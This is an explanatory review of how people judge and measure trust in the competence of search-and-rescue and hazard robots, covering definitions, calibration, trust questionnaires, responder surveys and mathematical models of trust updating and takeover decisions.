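# Trust in the Competence of Robots at Search, Rescue and Hazard Work

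## What it means to trust a robot's competence

Trust in a robot's competence is a person's willingness to depend on a robot because they believe it has the skill for a given task. Competence here means the robot's actual ability to do a particular task under particular conditions. Many authors use capability, ability or performance to mean much the same thing. Engineers and psychologists have studied trust in machines since the 1970s, often in process plants and cockpits. The same questions now arise in emergency work, where responders send drones and ground robots into places that could injure or kill a person.

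Suppose that part of an apartment block has collapsed. One operator (the person who directs, supervises or works beside the robots) has a drone with a thermal camera and a tracked ground robot with an arm. The operator and robots must find people under the slabs, call for help when they find someone, clear rubble from the stairwell, and check for gas, fire and unstable walls. The operator can give a job to a robot, keep it, or take it back halfway through. Nobody has time to test the robots first, so each choice depends on inferred competence, which is the operator's own estimate of what a robot can do and may be wrong.

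### Belief in skill and belief in intentions

Researchers mostly borrow one of two definitions of trust. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting that party to do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not anyone can monitor or control that party. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and machines, defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Both definitions require something to be at stake, so an operator practising with a drone over an empty car park hardly needs trust.

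Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances permit. They define trust as the attitude, while Mayer and colleagues define it as the intention. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) combines the two accounts by proposing that a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk, which produces the willingness to depend.

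A person's trust can rest on different beliefs about the other party. Mayer and colleagues list ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the truster) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable), and argue that each can vary independently of the others. In their account, ability is specific to a domain, so a firm may trust an analyst with technical work but not with making first contact with an important customer. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on remotely driven ground robots, applies this point to machines, noting that an operator might trust a robot's terrain mapping but distrust its path planning. Because trust can vary by task, Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, prefer the question "Do you trust X to do Y?" to "Do you trust X?"

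A teammate's integrity is whether others can count on it to act for the team, as distinct from whether it is able to. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026), which studies robots in search and rescue, treats integrity as a component of trust separate from capability and predictability. *Trust* (Law and Scheutz, 2019), a survey of experiments, similarly distinguishes performance-based from relation-based trust. The distinction can matter even if a robot has no motives. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own but carries those of its designers, and that people readily attribute motives to it anyway. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines inferred intention as a person's estimate of the robot's underlying motives or decision criteria, and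 distinguishes it from the robot's true ones. Its main example is risk. A drone may fly well in a storm, but its operator may still object that its software picks the stormy sector to find a few more targets.

In practice people do not keep these beliefs fully separate. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students each searched for coded cubes with a robot dog that a hidden researcher steered. For some students the dog was competent and found useful cubes, while for others it mostly failed. The dog was also either attentive, which meant following the student, hopping at a success and hanging its head at a disappointment, or aloof, which meant keeping its distance. Afterwards the dog gave advice on nine visual puzzles, and its advice was wrong on five of them. Students followed the wrong advice of an incompetent but attentive dog about as often as that of a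 competent one, and reported about as much trust. Trust was clearly lower only for the dog that was both incompetent and aloof. Students did notice the poor searching, rating the competence of the poor searchers at 5.5 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.0 for the good ones.

The effect on advice-taking was statistically borderline, and nothing was at stake in the puzzle. But the experiment suggests that friendliness can sustain a user's trust in a machine after the user has watched it fail, and that this trust can carry over to a task the user has never seen the machine do. Researchers call this carryover trust transfer.

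The opposite confusion also occurs, when people treat a lost connection as a teammate's failure to help. In an exercise that Webb and Hunt describe, the experimenters deliberately cut communication between participants and two rovers. One participant complained that the robot had not come to help, and added, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead."

### Trust and reliance

Reliance means acting on a robot's work or reports. An operator delegates by leaving a task to the robot, and takes over by taking back control of it. Delegations and takeovers are attractive measures of trust because an observer can count them, but they are imperfect.

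An operator may trust the ground robot and still not use it. Lee and See note that there may be no time to engage the robot, or that setting it up may take more effort than it saves. In the studies they review, people who trusted themselves more than the automation also tended to keep manual control. In hazard work, however, people commonly use a robot even when they are confident in their own ability. Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013) observe in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* that a soldier might always send a robot to a bomb, however sure the soldier is of being able to disarm it by hand. That choice reflects the danger of the bomb far more than the robot's skill.

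Wisniewski and colleagues describe the decision more exactly, as a comparison between what, in the person's view, could be gained or lost by using the machine and by doing without it, and how likely each outcome is. A ground robot that drops one block in five may still be the right choice for the stairwell if the alternative is sending a firefighter under a cracked slab. An operator who judges the robot's competence correctly can therefore still be wrong about whether to rely on it, because they have misjudged the danger of the alternative.

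### Calibration

Calibration is the match between inferred competence and true competence. Overtrust is believing a robot more competent than it is, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is believing it less competent. Lee and See add two refinements that matter for a robot with several functions. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates levels of competence. An operator who trusts a drone that finds half the survivors about as much as one that finds nearly all of them has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Smoke can ruin a camera within a minute, and an operator with low specificity over time will keep trusting the camera as much as before.

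In a search, overtrust means the operator marks a sector as done and moves the crews on while someone is still in it. Undertrust means people search the sector a second time, or enter a stairwell the robot could have entered, while another sector goes unsearched. Both errors have long occurred outside rescue work. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in after the automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

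Trust that is too low or too high does not reliably correct itself. Operators who do not trust a system seldom use it, so they learn little about what it can do. Those who trust it highly watch it less, and Lee and See note that trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

### Four jobs and the evidence they leave

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) breaks responders' missions down into elemental robot tasks, such as sensing, radio communication, dexterity and autonomy. The jobs at the apartment block require different combinations of these, and the operator can see much more of some results than others.

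To locate people, a robot has to bring a sensor within range of them and distinguish them from objects such as warm pipes. It succeeds if it finds everyone who is there, maps their positions correctly and sends no crew to dig where there is nobody. The operator sees the robot's finds and also learns of its false alarms (reports of something that is not there), because a crew digs and finds nobody. The operator does not learn of a miss (a failure to report something that is there) in this way, because the robot's report is the same for a room with an overlooked survivor as for an empty one.

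An operator who sees only the people a robot finds cannot work out its success rate without knowing how many were there. In an invented example, 20 people lie in 200 rooms. One drone detects nine in ten of them, finding 18 and missing two, while another detects six in ten, finding 12 and missing eight. If nobody rechecks the rooms, the operator sees only the 18 or 12 correct finds. A test course avoids this problem because whoever laid out the objects can count the ones the robot passed by. ASTM International, a standards body, has a search test for ground robots. According to DIN Media, it measures how well a robot can manoeuvre through complex terrain and inspect objects of interest.

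To call for help, a robot must recognise an emergency and get a message out through concrete, with a usable location, in time for someone to act on it. The operator can judge the alarms that arrive, but silence is harder to interpret. It has at least three possible explanations: there was nothing to report, the robot failed to recognise the emergency, or the radio link was down. A regular status message would rule out a dead link, but the operator still couldn't tell whether the robot had missed an emergency.

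When a robot clears debris, people can see how well it does the job. The robot needs reach, grip, strength and some judgement about which blocks are holding up others, and it succeeds if it opens a passage without anything falling on anyone. The operator watches the work on camera, including the half-finished stages and the dropped blocks. Testers can score much of the skill directly. In one dexterity test from NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots*, the robot uses a peg in its gripper to touch or enter oversized holes throughout its reach. This kind of inspection misses only a slab that the robot loosens without anyone noticing and that falls an hour later.

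Scanning for threats requires the right sensor in the right place and a sensible threshold. A good scan reports every hazard without causing needless evacuations. If the robot reports gas, somebody can check with a hand-held meter. If it misses gas, the operator may find out from an explosion, or the gas may disperse before anyone goes in. If the gas disperses, the robot's record looks the same as one from a building with no gas, and the operator may trust the sensor more as a result.

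The evidence about skill is therefore lopsided, and people's reactions may make it more so. Lee and See report that an automated system's worst behaviour weighs heavily in how far people trust it. An operator can see the arm drop a block but usually can't see that the drone has overlooked a survivor. After a long day, the operator could trust the drone too much and the arm too little, even if the arm had done the better work. This is an inference from studies of simulated plants, not a measured result about rescue crews. However, Lee and See also note that when automation gathers information, people can check it without depending on it, because the raw data remain available. An operator who watches the thermal video may catch what the drone's software misses, but one with four jobs may not have time to watch it.

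A robot's success at a job people can observe is not evidence that it can do one they can't. A steady arm, for example, does not show that the robot's gas detector is sensitive. The findings conflict on whether people extend their trust from one job to another in this way. In the plant studies that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Manor and colleagues found that trust did spread, from a cube hunt to puzzles. The difference may be that their students dealt with a single robot that walked beside them, while the plant operators dealt with separate pumps.

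### Whose skill does an outcome show?

Under teleoperation, the operator steers the robot from a distance. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out the task while the operator watches and can step in. Under full autonomy, the robot pursues a goal without step-by-step direction and reports back. Webb and Hunt recommend that a team agree in advance when to use each level. A slow rover that maps an empty building might run on its own, while an unreliable drone near civilians should drop to a lower level of autonomy.

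The level determines how much an operator can learn about the robot from a good or bad result. NIST's introduction to its robot tests (2022) gives the equation "Mission Success = Robotic System Capabilities + Remote Operator Proficiency", and a single result doesn't show how much each term contributed. If a teleoperated robot gets stuck on the stairs, the tracks may be too short or the driver may be out of practice. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi, who work on these tests at NIST, call operators' skills "very perishable". To keep operator proficiency constant, NIST's guidance calls for expert operators to drive the robot without seeing or hearing it directly, and treats their score as 100 per cent proficiency. Any other operator's proficiency can then be measured by comparing their score on the same robot with the experts' score.

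The guidance also calls for 10 to 30 repetitions, since a short run of successes doesn't rule out a high failure rate. If a robot fails on a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it completes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten successes in ten attempts are therefore compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as about 26 per cent. Thirty successes in thirty attempts lower that limit to about 10 per cent. An operator at a real collapse may have seen the robot attempt the job only twice, which is much weaker evidence of its reliability.

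Under supervised autonomy, when the operator takes over because the robot seems about to fail, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. Each takeover therefore removes evidence about a situation in which the operator doubted the robot. Lee and See similarly suggest that trust fails to recover fully after a machine improves partly because people have switched to manual control and no longer see the machine at work. The robot contributes most to the result under full autonomy, but even then a failed search may reflect only someone's decision to send a drone into a smoke-filled building.

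### What people believe before they meet the robot

An operator may learn little from the job itself, so the operator's prior beliefs matter more. Some people trust more readily than others, and Mayer and colleagues propose that this general tendency shapes trust before a person has any information about the other party.

A robot's appearance also affects how competent people think it is. Ososky and colleagues describe experiments in which people's ratings of a robot's reliability varied with its physical form. Participants also rated vehicle-shaped robots as more intelligent and more aggressive if they had arms. In another study, people assumed that a robot that spoke Chinese knew more about Chinese landmarks than one that spoke English. Manor and colleagues chose a robot dog partly because people associate dogs with search and rescue. Webb and Hunt warn about this association because the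 loyal, trained dog that people picture is different from the control loop inside the machine.

Reputation can affect trust before people have any contact with a system, even when the reputation is false. Lee and See describe a 1995 experiment on warnings in which a rumour that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the slower responses that false alarms normally cause. According to Webb and Hunt, responders may also judge a robot they have never used by their past dealings with its provider, such as a fire service or a military branch. This probably matters most when a team forms on the spot and has to extend trust quickly.

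Briefing and training are the sources an organisation can influence most. Webb and Hunt recommend that teams learn beforehand what their robots can do and where they are likely to fail, but leave open whether this works best hours, days or weeks ahead. High expectations alone can backfire. Ososky and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment with a diagnostic aid whose accuracy fell from 100 to 80 per cent. Its users were not told why, and they gave it lower reliability ratings than other people gave an aid that had been 80 per cent accurate throughout. In a separate study of service robots, warning people about a robot's limits reduced the effect of its errors on their ratings. Lee and See also report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. At the apartment block, that would mean telling the operator before take-off that a thermal camera cannot see through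 a concrete slab.

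## Questionnaires, surveys and interviews

Asking people is the cheapest way to find out what they think a robot can do. Researchers use trust scales (fixed lists of words or statements for people to rate), surveys, and group interviews with people who do the work. The answers can reveal inferred competence, but trust scales often also include items about honesty, manners or the rest of the team, so an overall average mixes these with skill.

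### Three trust scales

People answer each of the 40 items in Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction), published in 2016, with a percentage. For example, they estimate how much of the time a robot will "function successfully" or "have errors". This format works well for competence because a researcher can compare an operator's estimate of 70 per cent with the robot's actual success rate to measure overtrust or undertrust directly. The overall score can't be compared in this way because it also includes ratings of how "friendly" or "lifelike" the robot is and whether it will "keep classified information secure".

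Schaefer's 14-item short form leaves out friendliness and secrecy. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), an expert review, could identify only 11 of the 14 items in the original paper. *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021) used all 14, including the other three: "function successfully", "malfunction" and "have errors". These three bear directly on competence, so a researcher who used only the 11 would lose much of the scale's information about skill.

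Yagoda (2011), in *What! You Want Me to Trust a Robot?*, designed a scale for the whole human-robot team. The *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale* has 37 statements, and only the last eight concern the machine, its controls and its radio link. The others cover colleagues, planning, the task and the setting. That breadth is useful when a search fails because of the driver or the signal, but an operator who admires the robot and distrusts the supervisor will give a middling overall score. Yagoda defines competence as the ability to complete a task successfully, and dependability as how consistent and expected behaviour is, yet most of the statements use "reliable" or "dependable". An operator could therefore rate a gas sensor highly even if it never detects anything, because its behaviour is consistent.

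Yagoda asked 11 experts to rate the topics, then chose among them using a formula Lawshe published in 1975. If *n* of *N* experts call an item essential, Lawshe's ratio is (*n* − *N*/2) ÷ (*N*/2). With 11 experts the pass mark is 0.59, which takes nine votes. Yagoda used a five-point rating instead of Lawshe's three-point one and replaced *N*/2 with *N*/4, but kept the same pass mark. An item therefore needed only five votes, so passing shows weaker expert support than it would under Lawshe's formula.

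The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), by Malle and Ullman, separates performance trust from moral trust. People rate how well single words describe a robot, from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"), or mark a word "Does Not Fit". To develop the current version, Ullman had 92 people sort 41 trust-related words into groups of their own choosing. The words formed five clusters, which people most often labelled competent, dependable, moral, honest and caring. Each cluster became a subscale of four words. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the words in every subscale.

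| Scale | Items about competence | Items about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | "function successfully"; "perform a task better than a novice human user" | "pleasant"; "tell the truth"; "require frequent maintenance" |
| Yagoda's scale | "The sensor data is dependable"; "The end effectors are reliable" | "The supervisor is dependable"; "The social environment is reliable" |
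| MDMT, version 2 | "skilled"; "capable"; "meticulous" | "predictable"; "sincere"; "kind"; "has integrity" |

The HRI Scale Database scores each scale against 13 criteria, mostly about how its authors developed and tested it. Schaefer's scale scores 31 per cent. Yagoda's scores 77 per cent, although the reviewers judged that its items do not capture trust as Yagoda defined it (HRI Scale Database, 2024). The current MDMT scores only 23 per cent, largely because many of the details are in Ullman's dissertation and not in the published paper (*Multidimensional Measure of Trust*, 2024). These scores reflect the published documentation, and a high score doesn't show that a scale predicts what operators will do.

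### Whether people separate skill from character

*Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) tested an earlier version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) with 759 people online. Each person rated a robot after reading about it at work, for example picking out suspicious travellers at an airport, and again after reading that its behaviour had changed. Ratings of reliability and capability rose and fell together, as did ratings of ethics and sincerity, so the results supported two broad kinds of trust rather than four.

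The stories meant to change the robot's capability had little effect on any rating, but they varied whether the robot acted by itself or waited for a supervisor to prompt it, which is closer to autonomy than to skill. The reliability stories changed how often the robot completed its task, from seven times in ten to either four or ten times in ten. This change in competence affected scores on both performance subscales. A researcher interested in competence-based trust would therefore probably do better to use the whole performance score than the four competence words alone.

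Malle and Ullman report that scores on the subscales usually correlate strongly, often above 0.5, but they also describe a later study in which each subscale responded differently to new information. Benevolence ratings, for example, changed most when people learned about a robot's kindness. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* describes a 2023 laboratory experiment at the University of Southern Denmark in which moral trust fell sharply after a humanoid robot violated people's trust, while the change in performance trust was not statistically significant. Only 14 participants remained after technical problems, too few to show that performance trust was unaffected.

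*Mortal vs. Machine* proposes a simpler scale with two factors, ability and value congruence. Value congruence means the robot weighs trade-offs as the person would. An operator would have a similar concern about a drone that accepts too much risk in a storm. The scale has no benevolence items, on the grounds that current robots cannot feel goodwill and that many people skip such questions.

### How people interpret the items

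Chita-Tegmark and colleagues tested whether people think the items on trust questionnaires make sense for robots. They showed 78 people in the United States, recruited online, a story about a wheeled robot in an office building. The robot takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting room. Later, a fire alarm sounds, smoke fills the office, and the robot beckons the reader away from a lit exit sign. Each person rated the robot on one questionnaire and could mark any item as not applicable to this robot or to robots in general.

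On average, people rejected 34 per cent of the MDMT's moral items as inapplicable to any robot, but only 7 per cent of its performance items. Nobody rejected a Trust Perception Scale item as inapplicable to any robot, but people judged about 15 per cent of that scale's items inapplicable to this particular robot, which could not speak. Some competence items therefore apply only to robots with abilities that a rescue robot may not need.

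People who did rate the moral items often had to invent a meaning for them. One explained that robots follow logic, so "even if they say something that is dishonest, it is honest to them." Another strongly agreed that the robot was genuine because it couldn't be otherwise. Both answers raise the trust score without expressing much confidence in the robot.

In a second study, 126 people read either the evacuation story or one about a talking humanoid that broke a promise during a computer game. Those who read about the evacuation robot said that 19 per cent of the moral items did not apply to robots in general, compared with 4 per cent for those who read about the humanoid. Comparing the two robots' scores is therefore risky, because the same word can seem meaningless for a tracked robot but reasonable for one that talks.

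Removing the extra options hardly changed the average scores, so the criticism is mainly about what the scores mean. On the doubtful items, people tended to choose the midpoint of the agree-disagree scales, which a researcher could mistake for moderate trust, and zero on the percentage scale. A silent robot that leads everyone out safely could therefore lose points because it doesn't "communicate with people".

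Chita-Tegmark and colleagues recommend keeping both "not applicable" options, adding one for "not enough information", and reporting how often people choose them. They advise against deleting items that seem awkward for one robot, since they may make sense for another. They also want researchers to administer scales in a standard way, because some change the wording or replace a seven-point scale with a five-point one. Webb and Hunt suggest giving everyone the same briefing and defining the terms beforehand. For a rescue team, that could mean telling operators that "reliable" refers to finding people in smoke rather than starting up every morning.

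These remedies do not address another weakness. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that researchers validated both Schaefer's scale and the MDMT without real interactions, so the scales may not work reliably when a person meets a robot. The evidence from Chita-Tegmark and colleagues has the same limit because their participants read stories beside still pictures.

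### Comparing answers with actions

Researchers can avoid wording problems by counting how often an operator delegates to a robot, takes over from it, follows its advice or checks its work. But factors other than trust can also affect each of these behaviors.

A heavy workload, like danger, can lead operators to delegate. A takeover can show when someone acted on a doubt, but people also take over from habit or because a rule requires it. An operator looking at another screen won't take over, however badly the robot is doing. Following a robot's advice is evidence of trust only when the person might otherwise have chosen differently, so experimenters often make some of the advice wrong. Checking can reveal partial trust, as when an operator lets the drone search a floor and then replays the thermal video. But a department may require a second look at every floor, and an operator with no time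 will skip the check whether or not they trust the drone.

Unlike these counts, questionnaires can separate doubts about skill from doubts about intentions, and can ask about a robot that someone has refused to use. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), which used Schaefer's scale after people had worked with a robot, warns that such measures may not detect moment-to-moment changes in trust. Malle and Ullman recommend a ten-word version of the MDMT for repeated use, but stopping an operator to fill it in would disrupt a search. Webb and Hunt therefore point to signals that a computer can record during a mission, such as where people look, their pupil size and how closely their movements match the robot's. Eye tracking works only if the team wears the sensors, which is unlikely when a team forms on the spot.

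Even the same person can answer related questions about trust differently. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), ten people said before an experiment that they generally trusted a robot as a partner in simple tasks, but they rated their willingness to work with it significantly lower. The main reason seemed to be that they doubted the robot could tell what they were trying to do. Experiments with online games have likewise found that a single trust score predicts delegation poorly.

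### What emergency workers say

Surveys of emergency workers tend to ask more practical questions, such as which jobs a robot could do and how good it would have to be. In *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 responders, including firefighters, emergency medics, commanders and drone operators. The responders were recruited through the researchers' professional contacts in China, Japan, Germany, Iraq, Italy, Greece, the UK and the United States. The survey asked about robots that interpret a scene, for example by labelling victims and hazards and estimating the distance to a gas tank.

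The responders mostly welcomed such help. On average, they wanted the information to be 74.6 per cent accurate before they would trust it, but only 67.8 per cent accurate before they would find it useful. Many would therefore rely on a robot they didn't fully trust, presumably while checking its reports. Two people declined to give a figure. One would accept any accuracy as long as the team knew what it was, and the other said it depended on the occasion.

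A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish misses from false alarms. In the earlier invented example of a building with 20 people in 200 rooms, software that labelled every room empty would label 180 rooms correctly, giving it 90 per cent accuracy. It would pass both thresholds without finding anyone. It would be more useful to ask responders how many missed survivors or needless digs they would accept.

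*Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions with eight police officers from five departments in Virginia, a convenience sample whom the researchers recruited partly by visiting departments. The officers' accounts suggested that fleets of ground robots could help divide searchers among competing theories of where a lost person had gone, plan routes to suit that person's likely behaviour and reduce fatigue. The accounts also suggested a use for software that draws a searcher's attention to something in the video. The researchers had first shown the officers slides of robots patrolling a campus, and the officers were judging a possible use, since departments have not yet deployed such fleets widely in urban searches.

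The clearest reluctance was about driving at speed. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 volunteers at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. Yamaguchi works for the city's fire bureau. The respondents imagined riding as crew in a self-driving ambulance. They rated its usefulness for reducing workload at 4.5 out of 7, but trusted it less, felt more anxious and were less willing to ride in it on an emergency run than on an ordinary journey. The survey always asked about ordinary driving first, which may have increased the difference.

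Ten of the 34 respondents raised the difficulties of emergency driving, such as unpredictable road users and the need for human judgement. Nine doubted that the system could recognise situations and respond properly. Some of the reluctance was about blame. Although the imagined crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals, 19 respondents held the crew mainly responsible for a crash on an emergency run, while nine chose the driving system or its manufacturer. One person refused to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for what it did. A change in liability rules might meet that objection, but a more competent vehicle would not.

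There is little evidence from emergency medics or drone pilots as separate groups. The French survey *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on usefulness, acceptability and implementation conditions* (2026) concerns care robots, not rescue robots. It cites earlier research in which health workers were more willing to give robots lifting and logistics than clinical decisions. Ambulance crews may have a similar preference, but the survey did not test that. In the survey by Ruan and colleagues, the only person whose personal feelings about robots were more negative than positive flew a drone in the field. One case can't show whether experience makes people wary, but it is a reason to survey pilots separately from colleagues who have never flown a drone.

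Unfamiliarity probably affects many of these opinions. Gromek and Lowe (2025), in *Ground robot technologies in wildfire risk reduction*, report that firefighters do not commonly know how to use ground robots. In Himeji, only one respondent had ever ridden in a highly automated vehicle.

A survey commissioned by Verizon (2025), which sells communications services to emergency agencies, gives a more optimistic picture. The company Lexipol questioned more than 1,000 public safety professionals in the United States. Verizon reports that responders' daily use of drones and robots is "expected to triple in the next five years", and according to its press release, 48 per cent expect to use them daily within that time. These are predictions about equipment use, and people may expect to use a robot because their chief will buy one, whatever they think of its skill.

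### From opinions to conduct in an emergency

A fire department can learn from such studies which objections to expect and whether they concern skill, blame or lack of practice, but not how common each objection is. The samples of 8, 22 and 34 people came from researchers' contacts, a few police departments and a single fire station, and people who agree to help roboticists may like robots more than their colleagues do.

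People also fill in surveys under very different conditions from those of an emergency. In *From skepticism to standard*, Crouse discusses a 2025 survey of more than 1,600 firefighters by the trade site FireRescue1. Nearly all used thermal imagers, but only 15 per cent used command software and 4 per cent real-time GPS tracking. Crouse's explanation is that firefighters under pressure fall back on what they have drilled and set aside anything that needs setting up or interpreting. Thermal imagers became normal through years of practice in live burns. The same explanation could also apply to robots. If Crouse is right, a firefighter could sincerely rate a drone as highly competent and still not use it in an emergency.

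People may also rely on a machine more than they say they would. Crouse points out that firefighters use gas detectors partly because they have no other way to identify an odourless gas. Similarly, a responder who says a robot must be 75 per cent accurate may be comparing it with a careful human search. If the only alternative at the apartment block were no search, the same person might send a drone that finds six survivors in ten.

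## Mathematical models of how people judge a robot's skill

A trust score measures how much an operator trusts a robot at one moment. Researchers have built mathematical models to predict how the next failure will change that trust and when the operator will take over. Most of these models date from 2015 to 2021 and are based on experiments with simulated drones and cars, so they are evidence about how people judge machines, not about what robots can do now.

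### Counting successes and failures

The simplest of these models is a running tally. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over all the values from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, fix its shape. Each success adds a weight *w*ₛ to α, and each failure adds a weight *w*_f to β. The predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

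trust = α ÷ (α + β)

The starting values of α and β stand for what the person believed beforehand. The larger they are, the more evidence it takes to change the person's mind.

Suppose two operators test a drone in ten rooms, each with a hidden dummy, and it finds eight. Both operators start with α = 2 and β = 2, which gives a mean of 0.5. The first gives successes and failures a weight of 1 each and ends with a mean of 10 ÷ 14, or 0.71. The second counts failures double and ends with 10 ÷ 16, or 0.63. The first operator follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence. The second is closer to the people Guo and Yang studied, most of whom gave failures more weight than successes.

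However, someone who expects a robot to succeed will change their belief more after a failure than after a success, even if they weight the two equally. One more success would raise the first operator's belief from 0.71 to 0.73, while one more failure would lower it to 0.67. A researcher therefore has to estimate the two weights, as Guo and Yang did, to show that a sharp reaction to failure comes from overweighting it.

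Under the same arithmetic, experienced operators change their minds slowly. If the drone had found 80 dummies in 100 rooms, the first operator's belief would be 0.79, and another failure would lower it by less than 0.01. Such a small change is sensible if the drone's ability stays the same, an assumption Guo and Yang list as a limitation, but it is too small if smoke has just ruined the drone's camera.

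Unequal weights also cause an error that experience never removes. If a robot's true success rate is *r*, the model's trust eventually settles at:

*r* × *w*ₛ ÷ (*r* × *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) × *w*_f)

With a drone that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the first operator's trust settles at 0.8 and the second's at 0.67, however long they work with it. Treating these figures as inferred competence requires a further assumption, because Guo and Yang fitted the model to ratings of trust. Their participants rated the drones' reliability separately, and a person could know that a drone succeeds 80 per cent of the time and still report trust of 0.67.

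The ratings came from an earlier experiment in which 39 people supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. They steered the drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' pictures, but each task had its own display and they could see only one at a time. The drones' threat detector was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Guo and Yang's model describes most of the participants well, but four "disbelievers", as Guo and Yang call them, almost always reported very low trust whatever the drones did. The trust of some others, the "oscillators", swung up and down throughout, and a simple tally could not fit their ratings closely with any choice of weights.

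The tally also reduces every trial to a success or a failure. A miss therefore counts the same as a false alarm, although a miss leaves a survivor behind and a false alarm wastes a crew's time. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) relaxes this by updating trust at every step of a task, using a continuous score of the robot's performance. Such a model could lower its trust estimate when a robot arm grips a block badly, before the block falls.

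### When a belief becomes a takeover

A belief about skill leads to a decision only once the operator considers what is at stake. Suppose a successful search is worth 10 points and a failed one costs 5. The operator can take over for 3 points, the charge in an online drone game by Xie and colleagues, and would then succeed 80 per cent of the time. If *q* is the operator's belief about the robot's chance of success, the average results are:

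delegate: 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 15*q* − 5

take over: (10 × 0.8) − (5 × 0.2) − 3 = 4

Delegating is worthwhile when *q* is at least 0.6, so after the ten test rooms both operators would leave the search to the drone. If it then fails in an eleventh room, the first operator's belief falls to 0.67 and the second's to 0.56. Only the second would then take over, although both have watched the same drone do the same things.

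If the drone really succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the takeover is a mistake, because delegating would earn 7 points on average instead of 4. Because of the double counting, the second operator's belief stays above 0.6 in the long run only if the robot succeeds at least 75 per cent of the time. This operator would eventually stop using a robot that succeeds 70 per cent of the time, even though it would be worth using.

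The threshold has a general form:

minimum belief = operator's own success rate − (cost of taking over ÷ (value of success + cost of failure))

In the example, this threshold is 0.8 − 3 ÷ 15, or 0.6. If a failure lost the operator 45 points instead of 5, perhaps because it meant leaving someone under the rubble, the threshold would rise to about 0.75. Both operators would then have taken over after the first ten rooms, with no change in their opinion of the drone. A researcher who wants to infer trust from a takeover therefore needs to know the stakes and how well the operators think they can do the job themselves.

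This rule uses only the mean of the belief, so for a single search it makes no difference whether a belief of 0.67 rests on 15 rooms or 1,500. The number of rooms does matter over a long mission, because an operator with little experience of the drone has a reason to let it try and learn from the result. People may not calculate like this at all, and the rule is a standard to compare their choices against rather than a description of their thinking.

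### Inferring trust from interventions

Guo and Yang's model requires people to rate their trust during training, and its predictions improve if they continue to give ratings afterwards. A rescue operator has little time to do this. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes an alternative that Xu designed with Gregory Dudek, called OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model). OPTIMo treats trust as a hidden quantity and estimates it during the mission, partly from when the operator takes over from the robot.

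OPTIMo divides a mission into short windows, which last three seconds in Xu's main example. In each window it first predicts how the robot's performance will have changed the operator's trust:

expected trust now = previous trust + *b* + *w*₁ × (performance now) + *w*₂ × (change in performance)

Here *b* is a steady drift, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights that differ from person to person. The model allows for some random variation around this prediction. It then compares each possible level of trust with what the operator did:

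chance of a takeover = S(*a*₀ + *a*₁ × trust + *a*₂ × (change in trust) + *a*₃ × (other cause))

The function S(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The *a*s are also personal weights, and *a*₀ represents how inclined someone is to micromanage. The "other cause" is a reason to take over other than distrust, such as sending the drone to a new target.

In an invented example with only two levels of trust, an operator with low trust takes over in 60 per cent of windows and one with high trust in 20 per cent, and both levels are equally likely beforehand. If the operator takes over, the probability of low trust rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. If the operator doesn't, it falls to 33 per cent. But if operators at both levels would take over 90 per cent of the time when the drone has just received a new target, a takeover at that point is no evidence of either level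 of trust.

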